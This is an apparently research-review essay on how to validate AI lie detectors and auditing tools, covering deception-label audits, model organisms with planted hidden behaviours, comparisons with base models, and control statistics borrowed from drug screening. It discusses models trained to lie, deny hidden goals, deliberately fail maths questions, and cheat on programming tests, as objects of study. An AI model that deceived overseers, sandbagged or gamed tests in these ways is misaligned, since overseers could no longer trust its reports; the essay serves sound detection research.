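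A prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very difficult to convince it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that Gemini had probably updated its belief about its own identity, in which case "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake.

This last problem may already affect published scores. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a standard deception probe on ten datasets. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.984 on the Convincing Game, the dataset that inspired the Qwen experiment, and 0.374 on MASK's questions about known facts, which is worse than guessing. It did best on a dataset where the label is open to serious doubt. However, that doubt comes from an experiment on Qwen, and the paper used Gemma 2 9B, which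 may respond to such prompts differently.

Researchers can settle the role-play question by definition. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it fits the character, because the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. Under this definition, a model told to be a flat-earther is lying when it denies that the Earth is round. The same transcript might not count as a lie under a definition that requires intent to deceive. Coders could agree perfectly (an alpha of 1) under either definition, so a dataset has to state which one it uses.

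It is also hard to infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour. People often infer an animal's beliefs from what it does, because they know roughly what it wants. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody is sure what language models want, if anything, and that in a plain conversation a model only makes statements. If two of those statements contradict each other, they don't show which one the model believes.

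One option is to take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models when the reasoning states an intention to deceive. But any deception that the reasoning leaves out is then labeled "honest", so researchers can't use the dataset to tell whether a detector catches deception in general or only deception that the model puts into words. Training a model to lie shapes what it does, but researchers still have to check what it believes. The paper argues persuasively that nobody can yet show whether lie detectors work on strategic deception.

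### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

The most substantial reply comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) targeted lying instead of deception, so they had to show only that the model believed its false statement was untrue, not that it meant to mislead anyone. They then built two test datasets.

The first dataset contains prompted lies. It is built from trivia questions, after a language model removed those with wrong or ambiguous answers. The researchers kept a question only if the model under test answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, and took this as evidence that the model believed the answer. They then asked each remaining question once with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and once with one of 64 that encourage lying, which produced about 5,000 samples. Because some of the lying prompts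 involve role-play, they recommend this dataset mainly for comparing detectors.

The second contains trained lies from 13 model organisms. The researchers planted seven hidden behaviours in each of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, then dropped one pairing of model and behaviour because it did not produce lies consistently enough. One organism has a hidden belief that its user is a woman. It tailors its answers accordingly and denies the belief when asked, although the belief appears plainly in its chain of thought. The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief.

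Because they had also trained the reasoning, it might have been recitation, so they tested the belief on tasks outside the training data, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, which requires a masculine or feminine ending. On such tasks, the gender organisms built on Qwen 3.5 showed the trained assumption 60% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.6 showed it 78% of the time. An older organism that was supposed to believe its user was a woman had assumed a man in 23% of cases. Even a fully convinced model would score below 100%, since it can answer many of the questions without drawing on the belief.

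Asking the models about their behaviour would have been a poor way to check the labels. Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many earlier model organisms, claimed to have each of four planted behaviours in response to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have any of them.

Cooney and colleagues scored four detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so that 0.5 is equivalent to guessing:

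| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the "yes" or "no" after "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | Written reasoning and answer | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

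The first three rows give medians, and the judge's score on prompted lies is for the two Qwen models before the extra training. Training hid lies from at most one probe, the Did-You-Lie probe, which still scored 0.85 when the researchers put the gender instructions in a prompt instead of training them in. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier scored about 0.5 on the prompted version too, so they fail to detect this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained.

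Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in their method. To show that a model believes what it denies, a researcher must already have detected the lie, so the dataset can contain only detectable lies. The researchers found these lies by reading the chain of thought, which the winning detector also reads, so they call its score partly an artefact. The dataset would exclude any model that kept its real beliefs out of its reasoning, which is the kind of model an auditor should worry about most.

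Hollinsworth and colleagues retested the Qwen 3.6 organisms with larger probes and far more training data. Their probe's median AUROC on comparable questions was 0.94, against 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe, so much of the earlier failure was due to the detectors. But when they removed the chain of thought, the probe scored only 0.63 on the organism that deliberately fails maths questions in English. They suspect that this organism doesn't believe, in that conversation, that it has a hidden goal. The score rose to 0.93 once they placed an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation.

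This suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. A second tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also scored lowest on this organism, though its score was still 0.80. But all the lies in question came with reasoning that showed the goal, and the added example raised the probe's score on all eight organisms tested, so it may just make lies easier to detect. The argument is also dangerous because if a detector's failure counts as evidence that the label is wrong, no dataset can show that the detector is bad.

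### Two audits of lie labels

Some lie labels are wrong because of a factual error, regardless of what the model believes. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of honest and lying responses, includes a dataset called Harm Pressure. Its questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. If a model answers a question correctly under several harmless phrasings but wrongly under one that mentions harm, the dataset labels the wrong answer a lie. Every label therefore depends on WMDP's answer key.

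Cooney and colleagues checked the answer key using a model that doesn't refuse dangerous questions. The model flagged 20% of the questions as having a wrong answer marked correct, 8% as having several correct or ambiguous answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. Manual spot checks found a similarly high error rate, so perhaps a third of the key is unreliable. For Llama 3.3 70B's responses, the checking model disagreed with 13% of the labels on honest samples and 34% of the labels on lies.

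The gap between 13% and 34% probably comes from how the dataset's lies are selected. They are taken from questions on which the model changes its answer. A model changes its answer more readily when it is unsure, and it is more likely to be unsure when the answer key is wrong. Some of these "lies" may therefore be correct, and the model's earlier answers wrong. This fault can be avoided with the same design. When a version generated separately by another team was audited in the same way, 15 questions were flagged as ambiguous and only one label as wrong, and the researchers thought that label was right.

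Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate the error rate of their own dataset, FIBS, at 0.74% (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%). FIBS has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and its labels are easier to check. The researchers accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly establishes it, the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or the model had to learn it in training. FIBS relies mainly on the first kind. For example, if a tool reports that a customer's account is on hold and the assistant says the account is in good standing, a reader can label the assistant's statement from the transcript alone.

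Each family must also pass a quality gate. A strong language model, Claude Fable 5, relabels a random sample of the family's transcripts. The family passes if the sample shows that at most 5% of its labels would differ from the model's, with 95% confidence jointly over all families. With the correction for 29 tests, a family with no differing labels in its sample passes after 125 transcripts. A family with more differing labels needs a larger sample.

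One family, DolusChat, failed the test because the model disputed five of its 299 sampled labels, one more than allowed. The researchers removed those five transcripts and kept the rest of the family. This does little about errors in the unsampled transcripts. At the same rate of 1.7%, a family of 8,000 would still contain about 130 disputed labels. The measurement and the cut-off were sound, but failing the test had no consequence for the rest of the family.

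Both audits measure disagreement with a language model, so they miss any mistake that the auditing model shares with the labels, as alpha does. Getting a low disagreement rate can also mean discarding many examples. The label filter for FIBS rejected more than half of the 455,899 candidate transcripts, and the rejected ones were presumably harder to judge.

### How wrong labels cap a score

Let *a* be the share of "honest" labels that belong on lies, and *b* the share of "lie" labels that belong on honest statements. A perfect detector flags the mislabelled lies and gets marked down for false alarms. It also passes the mislabelled honest statements and gets marked down for misses. Its measured balanced accuracy is

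((1 − a) + (1 − b)) / 2 = 1 − (a + b) / 2

If all the disagreements in Harm Pressure were real label errors, a detector that never made a mistake would score 1 − (0.13 + 0.34)/2 = 0.765 and look mediocre. FIBS has equal numbers of both labels, so its overall error rate is the average of *a* and *b*, and the same detector would score about 0.993.

Imperfect detectors lose in proportion. If the label errors have nothing to do with the detector's own errors, then

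measured − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) · (true − 0.5)

and the same equation holds for AUROC. With the Harm Pressure figures the factor is 0.53. Two detectors with true scores of 0.90 and 0.80 would measure 0.712 and 0.659, which cuts the gap between them almost in half. Telling them apart with the same confidence would take about 3.6 times as many items.

Wrong labels may well explain part of the Did-You-Lie probe's fall from 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.65 on trained ones, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. If the probe were just as good on trained lies and wrong labels explained the whole fall, the equation gives *a* + *b* of about 0.52. If the honest labels were all correct, more than half of the lies would then have to be mislabelled, although each came with reasoning that stated the hidden belief.

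The cap fails when a detector makes the same mistakes as the labels. A judge that had memorised WMDP's faulty key, for example, could score above 0.765 on Harm Pressure. Anyone who sees such a score should check the detector, because either the audit overstated the errors or the detector reproduces them.

### Keeping only what the model gets right

The most common gate on labels of this kind is to discard every item the model answers wrongly when it has no reason to lie. Mueller and colleagues apply a similar filter before they look for concepts inside a model. In lie detection, the filter keeps mistakes from being labelled as lies, such as when a model gives the wrong capital for Mongolia because it never learned the right one.

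A model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence that it wasn't guessing. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore sample five answers to each question, and Hollinsworth and colleagues in one test require all ten answers to match. Repeated sampling reveals guessing when the answers vary, but a model can also favour the same guess every time.

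The filter changes which questions the results apply to. In an example with invented numbers, half of 1,000 questions concern famous facts and half concern obscure ones. A strong model answers 95% of the famous questions and 30% of the obscure ones correctly, so the researcher keeps 625 questions, 76% of them famous. A weaker model answers 60% and 10% correctly, which leaves 350 questions, 86% of them famous. Suppose a detector scores 0.95 on lies about famous facts and 0.70 on lies about obscure ones, whichever model tells them. It will score 0.89 overall on the strong model and 0.91 on the weaker one, so the weaker model's lies will seem easier to detect.

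Such a bias could distort any comparison between models. It probably doesn't explain the main trend Cooney and colleagues report, since on prompted lies all four detectors did better on more capable models, and the bias in this example works in the opposite direction. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this bias by keeping a question only if all three of their models pass. That makes the comparison fair, but it limits the dataset to facts that all three models know.

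A less obvious drawback of filtering by correctness is that it leaves every honest answer true and every lie false. A detector that only recognises false statements, and picks up nothing about belief, can then get a perfect score. Exposing such a detector would take honest mistakes, which the filter removes. The ten-out-of-ten rule of Hollinsworth and colleagues is better in this respect, because it requires consistent answers rather than correct ones. A question that the model always gets wrong can stay in, and if a hint then moves the model to the right answer, the model says something true that it doesn't believe.

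Neither rule applies to statements that have no neutral answer to compare against, such as a model's denial that it has a hidden aim. A high score on filtered trivia is evidence about lies that contradict well-known facts. Researchers who report such a score should also report the share of questions the filter removed for each model.

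## Checking models and data built with a known answer

Researchers can avoid disputes over labels by building data or models with a known answer. For example, they can stamp a white square on every picture in one class, or train a model to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turns to war. They then know what an interpretability method should find, so they can count a miss as a failure without needing a second annotator.

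However, the researchers know only what they put in, not whether the model uses it. If a network classifies the pictures correctly without using the square, a method that ignores the square is wrongly penalised. Planted behaviours could also be much easier to find than faults that arose by accident. For example, a model that learned to mention submarines from a few hundred examples may store the habit in a form that ordinary training would never produce.

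### Planted patterns and known programs

Suppose a researcher stamps a white square on every picture of a dog and on no picture of a cat, and a network learns to tell the two apart with 98% accuracy. It could be using the square, the shape of the ears, or both. Shuffling the labels first removes the doubt. The researcher labels each picture "dog" or "cat" by coin toss, whatever it shows, and then stamps the square on those labelled "dog". The animal now carries no information about the label, so a network that ignores the square gets only half of any fresh pictures right. If the network uses the square on a share u of the pictures and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

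u + (1 − u) / 2

so an accuracy of 98% means that u is 0.96. This proves that the network uses the clue, but the network had no reason to learn anything about animals. Half of the pictures also have no square, and for these a method that highlights important pixels has no correct place to point.

Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, computes a transformer's weights directly from a short program, without training. The program is written in a language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. Researchers know what every component does because the compiler assigned its function. But compiled networks are very different from trained ones, because each variable in the program normally gets its own dimensions, without the superposition found in trained networks, and the network does nothing except run the program. A method could therefore work perfectly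 on compiled networks and still fail on GPT-2.

InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small networks, gets closer to ordinary models by training each network to follow a program. For example, a program might output whether the sum of two digits is even, using one variable for the parity of each digit. The researcher assigns each variable to a component of the network. The researcher then runs the network on 3 and 5, for which the answer is "even", but overwrites the first digit's component with its activations from a run on 4 and 5. The program would output "odd" if its first variable changed in the same way, so training pushes the network towards "odd" too. Training also penalises the network if overwriting a component outside the planned circuit changes the answer.

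Mueller and colleagues used a network of this kind to check rankings of connections. Its guarantee is weaker than a compiler's because it covers only the swaps the researchers tested, and only to within the error they measured. The tests could miss a dormant pathway like those Liu and Chen planted.

### Traces of narrow training

These small networks can't hold a conversation, so tests of auditing tools use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 of them. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and doesn't admit to it when asked. The difficulty of the audits depended heavily on the training method. Models that learned from synthetic documents, which are invented texts describing the behaviour, were easier to audit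 than models that learned from demonstrations of it. Better training against confessing also made the audits harder.

One reason may be that narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a single thing, leaves a trace in the model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) measured the average difference in activations between fine-tuned models and the originals on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Adding a multiple of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text was often enough to reveal the planted behaviour.

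An auditor can therefore succeed by detecting that somebody recently trained the model on text about cakes. A fault that developed among millions of unrelated examples might leave no such trace. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace, even at one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones, which suggested an easy remedy.

### One behaviour, seven recipes

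In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms to find out how much the training recipe matters. They started from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with about a billion parameters each, and planted three harmless behaviours. One group of models was trained to treat eight false claims about baking cakes as true, such as that the oven should be at 450°F. A second group favours Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and a third mentions submarines in military contexts.

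Each behaviour came in up to seven versions. Six were made by further training a finished model on chat transcripts, synthetic documents or preference pairs (using direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated version was made by going back one stage and repeating OLMo's original preference training on 378,301 pairs, less than 2.5% of which carried the behaviour.

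The researchers then trained 96 students, which are clean models that learn from a teacher's answers. The teacher was either a model organism or, in some cases, an ordinary model with the behaviour written into its prompt. Teacher and student always had different architectures, because models that start from the same weights can pass on traits through data unrelated to those traits.

A behaviour is easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so the researchers tried to keep the expression rate constant. They measured this rate as the share of responses to 435 relevant prompts in which a judge model found the behaviour. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the versions of each behaviour had roughly the same rate. On new prompts, nearly all trained versions came within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. The exceptions were the OLMo cake models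 trained on documents, at about 24%, compared with about 31% for the integrated version.

The 6 points describe how well the matching turned out, and the match is looser for some behaviours than for others. Among the OLMo models that favour Italian food, expression rates run from 9.2% to 14.5%. The original model already scores 3.0%, so training added 11.5 points in the highest-scoring model, nearly twice the 6.2 points it added in the lowest. The same tolerance is much stricter for submarines, where the rates are between 75% and 81%. A better rule would limit the difference relative to what training added.

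The researchers also measured leakage, the rate at which the behaviour appears on 1,000 prompts that shouldn't trigger it. It averaged 0.14% and never exceeded 1.0% in the trained models of the main analysis. To test whether ordinary answers reveal the behaviour, they showed a language model the trained models' answers to unrelated prompts and asked it to guess the behaviour. It guessed moderately well for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers excluded these, their Gemma counterparts and all of their students from the main results. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for this check.

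With these controls in place, the interpretability methods still succeeded at very different rates. One of the methods is the logit lens, which takes activations from inside the model and converts them into words as if they came from the last layer. The score is the average probability that falls on words related to the behaviour. These are the results for the OLMo submarine models, at the best of three layers:

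| Training | Expression rate | Logit lens on the difference from the original | Logit lens on the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 0.034 | 0.0008 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 | 0.0005 |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 0.208 | 0.0005 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 | 0.0002 |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 0.687 | 0.0002 |

With the original model for comparison, the logit lens scores 20 times higher on the last model than on the first, though the first mentions submarines slightly more often. Without the original model, it scores higher on the first than on the last, but all of the scores are tiny. A benchmark built from any single row would be a poor guide to how well the method works on the others.

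Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, showed a similar spread. An investigator model using their descriptions named the planted behaviour correctly 41.1% of the time for trained models, but only 16.3% of the time for students of trained teachers, at matched expression rates. Accuracy was lowest for students of preference-trained teachers, at 5.6%, compared with 21.7% for students of document-trained teachers and 28.9% for students of transcript-trained teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data is often stylistically odd and leaves a signature, which a student avoids because it learns from its teacher's ordinary writing.

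Diluting the data was a less dependable remedy than it had seemed. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, mixing in unrelated data clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times. The quality of the unrelated data may partly explain this, since about 36% of one source consisted of duplicates, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. Replacing the submarine models' training data with newly generated examples generally made the behaviour harder to find.

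An ordinary repeatability test, with one recipe and three random seeds, would have missed all this and made the benchmark look stable. When the researchers retrained the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders, the scores changed little compared with the differences between recipes. This evidence is limited, because the methods did badly on nearly all the cake models and low scores have little room to vary. In any case, a claim about hidden behaviours in general needs replicates that use different recipes with matched expression rates, rather than different data orders. The differences within *AuditBench* are therefore hard to interpret, since Sheshadri and colleagues did not match expression rates between training methods.

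### Comparing a model organism with its base

Matching expression rates can't reveal whether training damaged the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose measuring that damage against the base model, which is the model before anyone planted anything. (This Wang is not the Wang of the indirect-object circuit.)

They begin with the behaviour itself, measured twice:

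r = share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the behaviour

r_c = the same share after the trigger has gone from the prompts

A good model organism shows its planted behaviour often when the intended condition holds (a high r) and rarely when it doesn't (a low r_c). For example, one planted behaviour is to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis whenever the patient is a woman. A model that gave this diagnosis to every patient would have a perfect r, and only its high r_c would reveal the problem.

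Four more measurements compare the rest of the model with its base. In the formulas, a subscript 0 marks the base model's value:

| Property | Measurement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Accuracy A on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | min(A / A₀, 1) |
| Chat quality | Grade S from a judge model on MT-Bench, a set of conversations | min(S / S₀, 1) |
| Natural reasoning | Accuracy c of a judge model in telling which model wrote a maths solution | min(2(1 − c), 1) |
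| Natural activations | Share t of words decoded from the activation difference that relate to the behaviour | 1 − t |

Each score is 1 when there is no measured difference from the base model. For reasoning, the judge sees examples from both models and would be right half the time by guessing, so an accuracy of c = 0.5 gives a score of 1 and c = 0.775 gives 0.45. The activation measurement follows Minder and colleagues. It averages the difference between the models over 10,000 passages of web text and decodes 20 words at each of the first five positions. Models built for a particular field get a fifth score, which is their accuracy in that field divided by the base model's.

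Each score needs its own cut-off, because an average can hide a trace that makes an audit too easy. For one of the OLMo cake models trained on documents, 25.2% of the decoded words concern the planted behaviour. Words such as "recipe" turn up even though the passages are random web text. The model's activation score is still 0.75, and because it does well on the other three measures, its average over all four is 0.91.

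The paper reports measurements of knowledge, chat quality and naturalness, but sets cut-offs only for the behaviour. To count as successfully trained, a model with the arthritis bias needs an r of at least 0.75 and an r_c of at most 0.05. For the two other medical biases, the limits are 0.60 and 0.30. Of 603 candidates, 163 passed, and the researchers left the rest out of their analysis. These checks are complete quality gates, but fairly rough ones, because each rate comes from 50 questions. If a model's true rate is 60%, its measured rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so whether it passes is largely luck.

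### Two released collections

Wang, Bau and Wallace first applied their measurements to Pando, a collection of models that recommend for or against buying a car according to a hidden rule. Its makers trained each model on 100,000 examples to answer only "yes" or "no". The researchers retrained 80 of these models by DPO, with the same hidden rules and the same required accuracy of 95%. The released models kept on average 86% of the base model's chat quality and scored 0.47 for natural reasoning, while the retrained ones kept about 94% and scored about 0.88. Both sets follow their rules equally well, so a check on behaviour alone would not have distinguished them.

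In 19 OLMo models from the *Lottery*, the damage again depended on the training recipe. Training on transcripts mixed with unrelated chat harmed conversation most. The cake model trained this way got a chat grade of 3.85, compared with 5.34 for the base model. Training on documents did little harm to the cake models' conversation but left the cooking words in their activations.

The scores would matter more for benchmarks if they predicted how well interpretability methods do. Among the released Pando models, nearly every tool was better at recovering the rules of models that had kept more of their knowledge. This doesn't show that the retained knowledge helps the tools, because the same was true of a baseline that sees only ten of a model's answers and can't benefit from the model's general knowledge.

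The correlations came from differences in how simple the rules were. Some rules that appear to have three steps reduce to a single condition because their branches happen to end in the same answer. Simple rules are easy to guess, and learning them does less damage to a model. Once the researchers controlled for how well a single condition could approximate each rule, the correlations vanished. Requiring a minimum level of general knowledge would therefore have favoured models with simple rules and made every tool look better than it was.

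Comparing each model with its retrained twin avoids much of this problem, because both have the same rule. The logit lens improved most where knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Changes in the four scores explained a further 25% of the variance in its improvement, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. They explained only a further 1% for the baseline that sees only ten answers. Of the other tools, only circuit tracing showed a statistically significant link, and that result was sensitive to leaving out single models.

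The *Lottery* models also gave a positive result, which deserves less weight. Knowledge, chat quality and natural reasoning correlated with the logit lens score at 0.76, 0.61 and 0.58, but only when the lens was applied to the model alone. When it was applied to the difference from the original model, the correlations for knowledge and chat quality were 0.16 and 0.01. Wang, Bau and Wallace also found that preference-trained models did better than the others on both the general measures and the logit lens, which accounts for most of the correlation.

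Szablewski and colleagues estimated a noise floor by scoring models against behaviours the models didn't have. The middle layer produced the highest scores in the submarine models, but its readings were at or below this floor when taken without the original model for comparison. The correlations may therefore describe differences too small for an auditor to use.

### Medical biases and merging

Wang, Bau and Wallace tested their measurements on more realistic behaviours by using medical exam questions to plant three biases in Llama 3.1 8B. One was the arthritis bias, and the other two were choosing aggressive treatment for young patients and low doses for Asian patients. They trained the models only on which answer to choose, so that any reasoning the models wrote when tested came from the base model's existing behaviour. An AI agent then audited all 163 models that had passed the behaviour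 check.

Again the scores correlated with what tools revealed, but the direction depended on the bias. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers, and counted the words in its output that pointed to the bias. Among models with the racial bias, higher medical accuracy went with more of these words (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender or age bias, better chat quality went with fewer of them (−0.40 for gender and −0.49 for age). So nobody could predict whether a stricter minimum score would make this test harder or easier.

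DPO preserved more medical accuracy than training directly on the biased answers. Mixing in ordinary chat data lowered the score for natural reasoning in all six comparisons, by 0.028 to 0.157, because the models picked up the formatting of the chat data. With one source of chat, 11.1% of their maths solutions contained bullet lists, against 1.5% for the base model. The activations had shown almost no trace before chat data was mixed in, so the mixing had little to remove.

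The researchers' own remedy is to merge the trained model with its base by averaging the weights:

W_merged = (1 − q) · W_base + q · W_trained

Setting q = 1 gives the trained model and q = 0 gives the base model, so lowering q scales down everything that training changed. The method works if the side effects shrink faster than the behaviour does. For one model with the age bias, r was 0.72 before merging, stayed about as high at q = 0.8, and fell below the required 0.60 only when q was 0.6 or less. Over the full range of q the researchers tried, the medical accuracy score rose from 0.82 to 0.97 and the natural reasoning score from 0.91 to 1.0. A sensible procedure is to lower q in steps and stop before the behaviour fails its check.

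That example shows a larger gain than average. The mean of all five scores rose from 0.958 with DPO alone to 0.970 with merging for the age bias, from 0.982 to 0.987 for race, and from 0.980 to 0.983 for gender. Only 58 of the 315 merged candidates passed the behaviour check, compared with 34 of the 72 trained by DPO alone. Merging is easy to try because it needs no further training, but it can add little to models that are already close to their base.

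### Whether the base model is the right standard

All four comparisons assume that a realistic model organism should resemble its base on ordinary prompts, an assumption Wang, Bau and Wallace state openly. The best argument for it is that departures from the base can reveal the planted behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) describes models from *AuditBench* that were trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, a model with the flattery behaviour replied that it was PRISM-4's habit of praising people.

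An auditor could catch such a model without understanding anything about its internals. In a comment on the post, another team reports a tool that ranks a model's completions by how much more likely they are under that model than under a trusted one. An auditor with this tool detected the hidden behaviour 73% of the time on *AuditBench*, more than with any other tool tested so far. If a model became deceptive in ordinary training, there would be no such documents for its completions to reveal.

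Other differences from the base model may be part of the planted behaviour, so a strict requirement to resemble the base could reject a model for having learned that behaviour. Arcadia Alignment also found that model organisms followed instructions less well than their base models and had less coherent preferences. One commenter objected that nobody should expect a model trained to flatter, or to write poetically, to follow precise instructions as well as before. A member of the *AuditBench* team added that the broken reasoning in its Qwen models probably came from training them without reasoning, and that the main results used Llama models.

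The same applies to faults that arise naturally. Suppose a model learns to cheat on programming tests during a long period of reinforcement learning. Its reasoning style may change enough that a judge could easily tell it apart from the model that entered this training. A faithful copy of the cheating model would then score low for natural reasoning, while a lightly trained imitation that cheats on cue would score high.

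A high score also doesn't make two models equivalent as tests. The submarine model with integrated preference training and the one trained afterwards on preference pairs alone both score at least 0.97 on all four comparisons. Yet the logit lens, when given the original model, recovers six times as much about submarines from the second (0.208 versus 0.034). The scores are useful for rejecting models with obvious damage, but a high score isn't enough to certify a model.

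Arcadia Alignment distinguishes two kinds of realism: a model can behave like a plausible product, or it can have acquired its fault in a plausible way. Benchmarks can check the first fairly easily, but the second is much harder to establish, and comparisons with the base model address only the first. The blog post *on model organisms 1* draws a parallel with mice bred to develop cancer. Their tumours often appear in young, healthy animals, while human cancers often occur in old people with weak immune systems. A treatment can work on the mouse disease and fail on the human one even though the symptoms look alike.

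How much a model organism's realism matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know whether a safeguard holds in the worst case may prefer an extreme model organism, even if it is unrealistic. But a claim that an auditing tool would find a natural fault needs evidence from natural faults. Neither Szablewski and colleagues nor Wang, Bau and Wallace tested their tools on a model that had acquired its behaviour by accident. The most informative experiment would rank several tools on model organisms that pass the checks, then on models with natural faults, and compare the rankings.

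*On model organisms 1* points out that AI researchers can rerun a suspect training process, an advantage over biologists, who can't create a new species. Integrated preference training is a step towards this, since the behaviour enters through a small part of a real training dataset. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 10.8% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% for trained models overall. The researchers still chose the behaviour and wrote it into the data, at a single stage of training. They expect behaviours that enter earlier to be even harder to find.

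## Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a test case that certainly has the effect in question, and a negative control is one that lacks it. A tool that reported a hidden behaviour in every model would succeed on all the model organisms, so researchers also need to test it on models without hidden behaviours to reveal its false positives. Drug screening has a standard quality gate that uses both kinds of control.

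### The Z′ factor

Drug screeners test thousands of compounds on plates with 96 or more wells, and they reserve some wells for controls. *High-throughput bactericidal assays for monoclonal antibody screening against antimicrobial resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* describes a fast test for antibodies that kill gonorrhoea bacteria. The researchers prepared 48 positive controls containing an antibody known to work, and 48 negative controls from cells that had gone through the same procedure without producing the antibody. If readings from the two groups overlapped, researchers couldn't tell from a single well whether a new antibody works.

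Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg (1999), in *A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation*, introduced a measure of this separation called the Z′ factor:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σp + σn) / |μp − μn|

Here μp and μn are the mean readings of the positive and negative controls, and σp and σn are their standard deviations. Nearly all values of a normally distributed reading lie within three standard deviations of the mean, so the fraction is the share of the gap between the two means that ordinary variation takes up. Z′ is 1 if the readings don't vary, 0 if the two three-standard-deviation ranges just touch, and negative if they overlap.

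The customary cut-off is 0.5, which leaves at least half of the gap between the control means empty. If both groups vary equally, their means must be at least 12 standard deviations apart. Less separation would be enough to tell the two controls apart, but a screen also has to pick out active compounds from many inactive ones. With a threshold three standard deviations above the negative-control mean, 100,000 inactive compounds would still produce about 135 false hits, and many useful compounds have weaker effects than the positive control.

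The cut-off varies between laboratories. Harvard's ICCB-Longwood Screening Facility sets an absolute minimum of 0.5. The Assay Guidance Manual, a handbook from Eli Lilly and a US government research centre, accepts 0.4 if every plate reaches it.

The same calculation works for a probe. Suppose a researcher trains probes on several samples of prompts. On a property that is certainly present in the activations, their accuracy is 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05. On labels chosen by coin toss, it is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Then

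Z′ = 1 − 3(0.05 + 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.40

The probe fails the customary Z′ cut-off of 0.5 and only just meets the manual's lower one. To reach 0.5, the standard deviations would have to shrink by a sixth. The manual also divides each standard deviation by √n when screeners average n wells per compound. With the same adjustment, Z′ would rise to 0.70 if users of the probe always averaged four independent runs.

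Z′ has known weaknesses with skewed data. In this example, the positive control's band runs from 0.75 to 1.05, although accuracy can't exceed 1. Scores near the maximum tend to have a long tail only on the low side, which a standard deviation can't represent.

Outliers can distort Z′ more. Suppose nine positive control probes score between 0.88 and 0.92, but the tenth fails to train and scores 0.50. The mean drops to 0.86 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.127. With a negative control of 0.50 ± 0.01, Z′ is −0.14.

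A robust version of Z′ replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.4826 times the median distance from the median. The factor makes the two measures of spread equal for normal data. In this example, the robust Z′ is about 0.81. *Statistical Foundations*, a guide from the instrument maker NanoTemper, recommends calculating both versions, because a large difference between them suggests outliers. This is good advice for probes too, since the robust version alone would not show that one training run in ten fails. The robust version doesn't solve the problem of skew, because it also treats both sides of the median alike.

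Z′ also depends on how strong the positive control is, so a researcher can raise it by choosing a property that is easier to read, without improving the dataset. The Assay Guidance Manual addresses this with another measure, β = |μp − μn| / √(σp² + σn²), whose cut-offs rise with the strength of the control. A β of 2 is excellent for a moderate positive control, but an extremely strong one needs a β of 7. The probe in the first example has a β of 6.9, which is excellent by the first standard and just short of excellent by the second. For a test dataset, the positive control should be about as hard to detect as the effects researchers hope to find.

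### Zero variation gives a perfect score

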